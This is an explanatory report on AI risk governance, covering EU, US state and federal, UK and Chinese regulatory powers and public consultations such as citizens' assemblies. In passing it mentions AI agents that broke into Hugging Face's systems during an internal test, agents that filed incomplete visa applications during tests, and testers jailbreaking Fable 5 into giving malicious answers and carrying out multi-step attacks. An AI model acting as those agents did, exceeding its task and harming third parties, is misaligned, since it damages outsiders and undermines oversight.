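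The EU's courts are stricter about who can sue. In 2021 the Court of Justice rejected a challenge to EU climate targets by families from several countries, because climate change affects everyone and the families had not shown that the targets affected them individually. That test may prevent anyone from bringing such a case over a risk that everyone shares.

These rights mostly concern decisions by public bodies. No American statute required an agency to approve Astra, so OpenAI did not have to publish a proposal for comment, and there was no public decision for a court to review. People harmed by a model can sometimes sue the developer for damages, but only after the harm has occurred. Public law therefore helps more as governments take over more decisions about frontier AI from companies.

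### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

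The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with yearly revenue of $68 billion, Anthropic's recent rate, the maximum would be about $2 billion.

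These powers let the Commission stop a model, but developers do not need its permission to release one. The Commission has to find a problem first, and by then people may already be using the model.

The Act also gives developers more procedural rights than it gives the people they endanger. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to reply, and the Court of Justice can cancel the fine. Companies that build products on a model have a specific right to complain about its developer to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Anyone else can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, but the Commission, not that authority, supervises general-purpose models. Someone who sued the Commission for being too lenient would probably fail the same test as the families in the climate case.

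### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act describes developers' duties in general terms and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on the code in September 2024, including developers, smaller companies, academics, safety researchers, copyright holders and civil society groups.

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs ran four working groups and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads two of the international expert panels, chaired the group on reducing risks, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on companies' internal governance. Two of the vice-chairs, Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, have co-written some of the main research on AI risk management and risk thresholds. The chairs did not work for the developers, but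 they came from the same small community as the expert panels' members.

The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final Code in July 2025, about two months late. Participants could comment in writing on each draft, and developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. These workshops made practical sense because developers would have to follow the Code and knew best whether a test was feasible. But Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the workshops gave developers privileged access. They said other participants mostly attended large online meetings where they could submit questions and vote on which ones should be answered.

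The list of harms that companies must assess changed significantly between drafts. The first draft required every signatory to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third moved it to a list of risks that companies might consider. The final Code always requires companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have much more freedom to decide that they have found none.

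Reporters Without Borders left the process in March 2025 because it thought the Code neglected people's right to reliable information. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act also objected to making it optional to address some risks. Meta, by contrast, refused to sign because it argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and dozens of European companies asked for a two-year delay to the Act's main duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

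Complaints from both sides do not prove that the result was balanced. The published drafts show that discrimination was dropped from the compulsory list, but not whether developers' workshops, written comments or the chairs' own judgement caused the change. An American agency that made a similar change to a binding rule would have had to explain it well enough to satisfy a court.

The Code also lets developers make the first decision about how much risk is acceptable. Each signatory defines its own levels of risk, explains why they are appropriate and sends the AI Office a report on every new model covered by the safety chapter. The Office can reject the explanation. The public gets summaries at most, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how strict the Office is.

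### California and New York

California's SB 53, the transparency law that also protects some whistleblowers, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does at least $1 billion of damage.

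New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have let the state, and eventually its courts, judge how much risk was too much. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's.

Developers therefore set the acceptable risk under both laws. California does not require them to hire an outside evaluator, but they must disclose the extent to which they used one. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, which will have to report incidents within 72 hours.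 Penalties there can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The public can read the frameworks and the reports on new models, though companies may remove trade secrets and security details from them. Incident reports stay confidential, but California will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. Its law also lets any member of the public report an incident, which gives people outside the industry a small formal role. For example, someone whose company was attacked by AI agents could report it without waiting for the developer.

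These laws do more than require disclosure, because a state can penalise a developer that breaks its own published framework. But a developer may loosen its framework if it publishes a justification. A $1 million penalty is also less than 1/2,000 of the EU's maximum for a company of Anthropic's size.

Other states have taken up the subject, including Illinois with SB 315. Developers can challenge such laws in federal court. The law firm Pillsbury reports that xAI sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and that the US Justice Department intervened in the case.

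### A federal order without public reasons

The US government had no comparable law on frontier AI in June 2026, but that month it shut down two models within hours.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. He had withdrawn an earlier version because of worries about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The signed order asks agencies to design a system in which developers voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release. It does not authorise compulsory licensing (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The National Security Agency will administer classified benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), so the public cannot know what a model has to do to pass.

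Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 p.m. without specific details of the government's concern. It disabled both models for all customers because it saw no other way to comply.

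Anthropic believed the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had seen only a narrow example, and that other companies' models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute took a few hours to get Fable 5 to give malicious answers to single questions, and after two more days could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. These findings may not have influenced the decision, since The Wall Street Journal reported that a warning from Amazon had alarmed the Commerce Department.

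The government published neither the order nor its reasons, according to Just Security, a legal forum. It most likely relied on its power to control exports. Under this power, according to Lawfare, officials can send a company a letter saying it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public comment. Export control law also exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's usual court review.

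An essay in the Harvard Law Review expresses doubt that the provisions cited in the letter applied. One provision concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including Russia and China, while the order covered nearly all foreigners. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The department relaxed the controls on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The shutdown may have been justified, but nobody outside the government could judge that without the evidence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called the lack of known facts troubling for the rule of law and wanted Congress to pass a framework. Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome, also said the government should be able to block unsafe models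 through a transparent process set out in statute.

Developers at least have lawyers and access to officials. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had asked a federal appeals court to review a Pentagon notice against it (*Brief of Petitioner*, 2026). But the people who used Fable 5, and those whom a jailbroken version might have endangered, had no part in the decisions to suspend and restore it.

### Federal agencies and the bills before Congress

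The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's testing body. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it has voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate models before release for national security risks, mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that three more companies signed in May 2026. CAISI itself cannot make a company wait for its results before releasing a model.

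The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more legal power but a less suitable mandate, which is to protect consumers and competition. It can compel companies to hand over documents, and in principle it could act against a developer that misled customers about its safety tests. On 30 September, the day after several AI companies signed the White House Accord, the FTC revealed that it was investigating the whole industry, including those companies. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) objects that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, then joined the task force that manages the government's relations with the companies he was investigating.

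That task force, the Super Intelligence Force, had 120 days to send its recommendations to the president, so its report is due in about February 2027. It is considering whether to recommend a legal duty to report hacking and other incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its chair, Jay Clayton, has said that developers are responsible when their products hack websites. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes a recent incident in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests.

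Trump said the Force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Officials choose whom to invite to this kind of outreach, and nobody is entitled to a reply. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, criticised the Force for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

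Trahan has her own bill, the FRONTIER Act. It is one of three that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ over who sets the standard and who does the testing:

- The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations, the private bodies that California's SB 813 would also have used.
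- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, also relies on those organisations but would require a licence before each release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models against government standards, even before internal use. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models improved.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to having a public body decide how much risk is acceptable. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have a clearer claim to compensation.

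A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but it could release the model if the government missed its deadline. An agency with too few staff to finish in time could therefore lose its power to block a release.

Congress has also become less willing to override the states. In June, a bipartisan draft from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws.

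Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump has resisted binding rules and can veto a bill. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants stricter regulation, points out that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. Even if all of them voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to join them. Wiblin suggests adding AI measures to bills that the president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill, and making company staff testify under oath. Congress can hold hearings without the president's consent, so it may learn a good deal about frontier AI well before it can regulate it.

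### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department. Parliament has given it no power to demand access to a model, impose a limit or delay a release. It tests models with developers' permission, and it can publish findings or warn ministers. Its work on Fable 5 and Astra shows how much a skilled public body can learn through voluntary access, but developers decide how far to act on its findings.

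China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulate services offered to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Inspectors can require the provider to explain its training data and methods. The Measures do not apply to research or internal use that is not offered to the public in China, so they would not cover an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

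Chinese ministries must normally publish draft rules for comment, usually for at least 30 days, and the Cyberspace Administration of China did so before issuing the Measures. The exemption for research appeared in the final version. But Chinese courts do not hear direct challenges to such rules, and the Measures require content to uphold "core socialist values". A government can thus hold strong powers over AI and consult the public while protecting itself from criticism.

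| Body | May demand information | May set limits | May block | May fine | Must consult the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes | Reviews limits that developers set | Yes, including recall | Up to 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not on individual models |
| California | Required reports | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation, through a court | Not on individual models |
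| New York, from 2027 | Required reports | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not on individual models |
| CAISI | No | No | No | No | No |
| US Commerce Department, under export law | Yes | Through licence conditions | Foreign access, which in June led to a full shutdown | Yes | No |
| FTC | Yes | Through rules or orders on business practices | Through orders or a court | Mainly for breaking an order or rule | When it makes rules |
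| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes | Yes | Public services | Under other laws | On draft rules, not on individual approvals |

### How strong is regulators' claim to decide?

In a democracy, a regulator's authority comes from voters through a statute, unlike that of a company board or auditor. That is a good reason to let regulators decide how much risk is acceptable. Critics object that regulators depend on companies, give in to politicians and work too slowly.

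Companies build the models and run most of the tests, so a regulator that relies on their reports may only be approving the companies' self-assessments. The problem could get worse. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that it is getting harder to understand why models act as they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). But a regulator with legal powers can at least make companies answer its questions. It can also compare results from several companies, which a developer usually can't do because its rivals keep theirs secret. To do either well, the regulator needs staff who know what to ask for.

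Politicians can also press a regulator to be lenient or to punish a company they dislike. Austin reports that Trump warned the leading developers of criminal and regulatory action if they slowed their work. A developer that feared this might release a model it would otherwise have held back.

Political influence is sometimes appropriate, however. If elected officials could never influence a regulator, its decisions would be no more democratic than an expert panel's. Congress or a president should be able to change how much risk the country accepts, but only through public rules that apply to every developer. The June order had some input legitimacy because it came from an elected administration, but very little throughput legitimacy because the public could not see the reasons or the evidence.

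The complaint that regulators and legislatures are slow is harder to answer. The EU's Code took about ten months to write. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. At the doubling times the UN panel cites, the tasks AI systems can do would become roughly 6 to 23 times longer in those 18 months. Rules written for the systems that exist when Congress passes the law might miss what matters about later ones.

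Public procedure can still allow for emergencies. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded similar aircraft the next day. It published an order naming the danger, the aircraft and the inspection they needed before flying again. An AI regulator could have a similar power to stop a model at once, provided it published its reasons within days, leaving out only details that would help attackers. The order could lapse after, say, 60 days unless the regulator had taken and answered public comments. The SAFE AI Act would provide part of this by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately.

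## What have citizens' assemblies and company consultations changed?

American agencies that invite written comments on a rule tend to hear from organised groups and people with time to write. A citizens' assembly draws its members by lot, so it can include people who would never have sent a comment. Since 2022, AI companies have borrowed parts of this method for their own consultations. Malkin and Alnemr's *Big Tech-Driven Deliberative Projects* reviews projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. A few consultations changed how a chatbot behaves, but none is known to have let the public decide whether a company should train or release a model.

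### How an assembly works

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held an assembly in spring 2026 on how its government should use AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that thousands of residents received invitation letters. The organisers chose a group that matched the county's demographics from those who replied. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* had announced 40 members, but 29 took part.

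Organisers balance the group because volunteers are rarely typical of the public. According to New America's *Comparing Citizens’ Assemblies across the United States*, a non-profit used software to generate 1,000 possible panels of 64 people for an assembly in Montrose, Colorado. Each panel mirrored the area's mix of ages, races, incomes, genders, party affiliations and neighbourhoods. Organisers who use this method can draw one panel at random, so nobody picks the individual members. Balancing cannot correct for everything, because people who answer a letter about AI probably care more about politics or AI than those who ignore it.

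The members then hear evidence and question the speakers. In Snohomish, the speakers included law and IT professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. Facilitators led small-group discussions and had members act out scenes, such as a heart attack victim's call to an obtuse AI operator. The work took about 40 hours over three weekends, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*.

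At the end, the members voted anonymously, and a recommendation needed 80% support to pass. They passed 35, including ones saying that humans should always make the final decisions and that staff should disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails. A proposal that the county should not use AI to replace a whole department got 79%. If all 29 members voted, 23 were in favour, so it failed by one vote.

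The sponsor then has to reply. Snohomish's councillors said they would take the recommendations seriously and consider making them law, which left the councillors free to reject any.

The assembly's remit did not cover frontier models, but one of its debates came close to the question of acceptable risk. Some members proposed that the county should stop using any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others wanted a limit nearer 5%. The group debating this limit included a social worker, a teacher and a trainee police officer. Frontier developers mostly decide for themselves which thresholds would require them to halt.

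### What the companies asked

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an early exercise in which the non-profit asked 1,000 Americans, in June 2023, what mattered most to them in making AI safe. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants repeatedly chose between two statements and could add their own. They did not discuss the question with one another, so the exercise was closer to a survey than an assembly.

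The statement participants ranked highest was a worry about relying too much on a technology that people do not understand. Oversight, understanding and governance all outranked any specific danger. Statements about advanced AI, including systems that take over, came sixth out of 15 categories. Getting rid of regulation ranked last.

OpenAI had agreed to consider and respond to the results. Its staff met six of the participants. In its written reply, OpenAI accepted that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation, but it mainly pointed to work it was already doing and did not promise any specific change.

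In the same year, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI grant programme paid ten teams $100,000 each to build ways for the public to help set rules for AI behaviour. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that nearly 1,000 teams applied. She complains that the programme never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. OpenAI did create a small team in early 2024 to continue the work.

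Anthropic went further in one respect, by training a model on public input. For its Collective Constitutional AI project, also run with the Collective Intelligence Project, it asked roughly 1,000 Americans in 2023 which principles a chatbot should follow. It turned their answers into a constitution, a document of principles used in training, and compared the resulting model with one trained on a constitution written by its staff. According to Landemore, the model trained on the public's version was less biased in some areas. Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of Claude 3, a commercial model released in March 2024.

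Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which runs deliberative polls. Participants answer a questionnaire, read briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and answer the questionnaire again, so researchers can see whether participants' views change. Meta first used the method in 2022 to ask nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality. Its first forum on generative AI followed in 2023, and *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

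According to Democracy Technologies, participants in that forum considered two questions, which were what principles should guide chatbots when they give advice and when they interact with people. Meta held another forum in 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* finds a recurring view that many uses of chatbots are acceptable as long as people are properly informed. The article gives a total of 1,500 participants across two forums, while Landemore gives more than 1,000 for each.

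Some of the early exercises had no company sponsor. The US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence brought together about 40 Americans online in 2023 to discuss risky applications of AI. Its members could make recommendations but had no authority over any developer.

### What followed

Most of the exercises since 2025 have again asked how AI should behave.

In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should respond. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, which describes how the models are meant to behave, and changed the Spec in some places where the two disagreed. This is probably the clearest case of a consultation affecting a leading company's rules, though OpenAI chose the examples people judged and decided which disagreements should lead to a change.

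In 2025 Anthropic had an AI system interview nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which, according to Landemore, a small internal team had written with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. Although the company had shown that it could ask the public for principles, it did not do so for the most important document of that kind it had produced.

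The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab widened its work from Meta to a group of companies that included Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, a collaboration that the lab's *People Shaping AI* calls unprecedented. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* records that 503 people in India and the United States took part in a forum in November 2025 on how people should use AI agents and where users saw the most value in them. The non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked people around the world how much they would trust agents to act for them, in a related survey described in its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*.

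These questions were sensible to ask before agents became common, but they concerned people who use agents. Hugging Face was not using the agents that broke into its systems eight months later, so a question about where users see value would not have covered its interests.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they were asked about | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk priorities, with OpenAI, 2023 | 1,000 Americans | Which safety concerns matter most | A written reply without a specific commitment |
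| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | An experimental model, then one principle in Claude 3 |
| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | Accounts differ | How chatbots should treat people | Published results; Meta decides what to do with them |
| OpenAI's Model Spec exercise, 2025 | More than 1,000 people worldwide | How models should respond | Some changes to the Model Spec |
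| Industry forum on agents, 2025 | 503 people in India and the US | How people should use agents | Published results; the companies decide what to do with them |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 residents, by lot | The county's own use of AI | 35 recommendations for the council |

### Who has asked the public whether to build?

Deciding how a chatbot should give advice assumes that the chatbot will exist. A person may want it to be polite and truthful and still think that nobody should release it. All of the exercises in the table left the decision about release to the developer, except the one in Snohomish, where it never came up.

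The 2023 exercise on risk shows how the framing of a consultation can exclude some views. Before the voting, the organisers removed statements they could not act on, giving as an example a participant's view that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. This rule was reasonable for a project meant to find topics for safety tests, but it meant that readers of the final ranking could not tell how many of the 1,000 participants wanted AI development to stop.

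Austin quotes the opinion of OpenAI's Sam Altman that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". This is a judgement about how much risk the public should accept, and OpenAI could have put it to a random sample of the people who would bear that risk.

Governments have sometimes asked the public whether to build or stop other technologies. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different species, and the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, feared a plague. The city council secured a pause in the riskier experiments while a board of residents studied the research. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) lists a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor among the board's members. The city appointed the members rather than selecting them at random.

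After months of hearings, they recommended allowing the research under safeguards similar to those that scientists had proposed, and the council made safeguards law in 1977. One observer credits these clear rules with turning Cambridge into a centre of biotechnology. Having Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the same city probably helped at least as much.

In 2017, South Korea asked a group of randomly selected citizens to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The government halted construction for about three months and promised to respect the outcome. After studying and discussing the issue, 59.5% of the 471 citizens voted to finish the reactors. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned to cancel them, but his government resumed construction.

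Both groups of residents supported going ahead, which is some evidence against the fear that ordinary people will reflexively ban whatever sounds dangerous. They could influence the decision because an authority had paused the work and could have stopped it permanently. An assembly on a frontier model would need a sponsor with the same power. At present that would usually be the developer, or a government that had first passed a law giving it that power.

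### What France did with 149 proposals

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had a much more powerful sponsor than any AI exercise: President Emmanuel Macron. In October 2019, 150 people chosen by lot began working out how the country could cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron promised to pass their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulation.

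Members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate submitted 149 proposals in June 2020. President Macron rejected three within days, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends. The members met again in February 2021 to grade the government on how far it had taken up their proposals, and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. That August, Parliament passed a climate law that contained weaker versions of many of the remaining proposals.

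People still disagree about how many proposals the government adopted. Reporterre, an environmental news site, calculated in March 2021 that the government had adopted only about 10% unchanged, or roughly 15 of the 149. The government claimed to have adopted most of them, but it also counted measures that it had partly carried out or had started. The rule on domestic flights shows why the counts differ. The Convention wanted to end flights on routes where a train took less than four hours, and parliament set the limit at two and a half. That proposal could be counted as either adopted or rejected.

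Neither method measures how much influence the public had, because each counts a compulsory home renovation programme the same as a small information campaign. A better count would weight each proposal by the emissions it was likely to save. Similarly, for an assembly on AI, ten adopted rules about chatbot labels would matter less than one rejected limit on catastrophic risk.

Parliament had good reason not to approve everything, since voters had elected its members but not the assembly's 150 members. Macron's promise caused the trouble. Ireland handled a comparable assembly better by holding a referendum. The assembly recommended legalising abortion, and about 66% of voters agreed in 2018. Voters in Fort Collins, Colorado, have also approved an assembly's recommendations. A referendum leaves little dispute about whether an assembly's recommendations were accepted, and it gives the result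 an authority that selecting members by lottery cannot.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

No parliament could hold a vote for the whole world. The idea of choosing people at random to govern AI goes back at least to *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that organisers were already setting up a permanent global assembly, though its first subject was climate.

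In September 2026 Landemore returned to the idea with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that agreement between chief executives is not enough, because companies fear their rivals and the US and Chinese governments fear each other.

Landemore and Tang think this race is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and settles for the hare only after losing confidence that the others will stay.

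A small drop in a developer's confidence that its rivals will slow down can change its own decision. Suppose it values a successful joint slowdown at 10, racing at 4, and slowing down while somebody else races at 0. Slowing down is then the better choice if the chance that every rival will slow down is above 40%. With five rivals, each independently 90% likely to slow down, that chance is 59%. If each is only 80% likely, it falls to 33%, and the developer races even though it would have preferred a joint slowdown.

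The solution is therefore assurance, which requires a way to check what everyone is doing and a witness everyone believes. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could do some of the checking. But the labs would hire them and set the thresholds they apply, so rivals, especially rival governments, would have little reason to trust their reports. Landemore and Tang propose an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of labs and governments.

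The argument depends on how the players value winning. If a developer thought that racing while the others waited was worth 12, it would race even if it were sure they would keep their word. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and a witness could only report the defection. Landemore and Tang assume that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that expects to win the race safely would reject that assumption.

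The United States and China would not necessarily both trust a global assembly chosen by lottery as a witness. If 100 seats were allocated by world population, about 18 would go to Indians, 17 to Chinese citizens and 4 to Americans. The US government might object to that allocation and doubt that members from China could safely contradict their government.

Even a trusted assembly could not inspect a data centre by itself or make anyone switch it off. It would need a treaty to bind a country, with governments giving inspectors access and agreeing in advance on the consequences of its verdict, and a national law or a contract to bind a company. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed that an assembly with members from all over the world replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board. That could bind OpenAI without a treaty,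 but it would not bind OpenAI's competitors.

In an August 2026 essay, Landemore proposes a more modest aim, a global constitution for AI with the force of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could invoke it for decades. She would start with a quick worldwide consultation through ChatGPT, Gemini and similar services, continue with online discussions among participants, and finish with local, national and global assemblies. She suggests that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or preferential chip supplies. Only the governments and companies that control the research and chips could impose this penalty.

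The plan's first stage has a conflict of interest, because the companies would collect and summarise opinions about themselves. Their models may also distort the results. Landemore cites The Economist's comparison of 25 models, in which some expressed more secular or individualist values than any society in a survey of 88 countries. She treats the first draft as something for people to correct, which is reasonable only if the later stages take place.

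### Two smaller proposals

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. About 30 organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and groups in India and Uganda. It launched a white paper in July 2026 around the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, and later that month published recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules, so a formal place in it would let citizens put their views to governments and perhaps get an answer.

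*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes an American body with more influence, the People's AI Constitution Council. Its 100 members, chosen at random from across the country, would serve for two years after three months of training. They would select three constitutions for AI models from candidates submitted by labs, research groups and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A developer would have to train its models on one of the three only if it wanted federal contracts.

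This would give randomly chosen citizens a real decision, backed by money. However, the members would choose among texts written by others, and the government's testing centre, CAISI, would help prepare their training and vet the candidates. Frazier's Council would also decide only how models behave, not whether a developer may build them, so a company could adopt the best of the three constitutions and still release a model that was too dangerous.

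### Token participation and other objections

Most of the company consultations count as informing, consultation or placation on Arnstein's ladder, because the company could always decline the advice. Rose, who helped build Meta's programme, writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that many of the early initiatives were "easily siloed away from core governance". The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* likewise warns that online platforms can engage people without giving them influence unless institutions commit to using the results.

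The record mostly supports this criticism, although the changes to OpenAI's Model Spec were real. Participants have had some influence over behaviour that a company loses little by changing. The best remedy is for sponsors to state before the first meeting which decision is open and when they will respond, and later to explain publicly why they rejected each recommendation they did not accept. South Korea's government made its promise before it knew the result, which went against its policy.

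Rose also argues that participation restores trust. He cites Tang's finding that citizens' trust in Taiwan rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, after a series of reforms that included new digital tools. But voters changed the governing party in 2016, and Taiwan handled the first year of COVID-19 unusually well, so it is hard to say how much the reforms contributed. Trust is also evidence of perceived legitimacy, and a company could gain it from a well-run forum that changed nothing.

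Sponsors can also steer a group by choosing the questions and speakers. In Snohomish, one participant complained that facilitators dismissed concerns about the environmental effects of data centres as outside the county's control. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations, which the organisers eventually agreed to print as an appendix. In the 2023 exercise on risk, the organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, but participants wrote all of the top five. Members can therefore resist a narrow brief to some extent, especially if they are allowed to add to it. This would be easier if an independent body chose the question and the developer had no control over the speakers.

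Another criticism, made in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, is that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to random selection and deliberation and too little to enduring publics, the lasting groups through which citizens act together. An assembly dissolves after its last weekend, so unlike a union or a political party, it cannot punish a sponsor that breaks a promise. The members in Snohomish seem to have seen this problem, because they recommended a permanent oversight board that would include residents. An assembly probably works best when lasting organisations are ready to campaign for its recommendations.

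Cost is a weaker objection. The French Convention cost somewhat more than €5 million, roughly Anthropic's recent hourly revenue. A global assembly would need interpreters and much more travel, but a developer or a rich government could easily pay for it. The burden on participants is more serious. Snohomish provided childcare and paid $500 for about 40 hours, but that is $12.50 an hour, less than the state's minimum wage. Himmelreich's worry that participation favours people with time to spare applies even to a lottery if the pay is that low. The problem is worse at events that don't select their participants. Utah's Common Ground discussions of AI in 2026 were open to everyone in the community, according to The Daily Universe's *Utah Common Ground leads public forums on AI policy making*, so the people who came had selected themselves.

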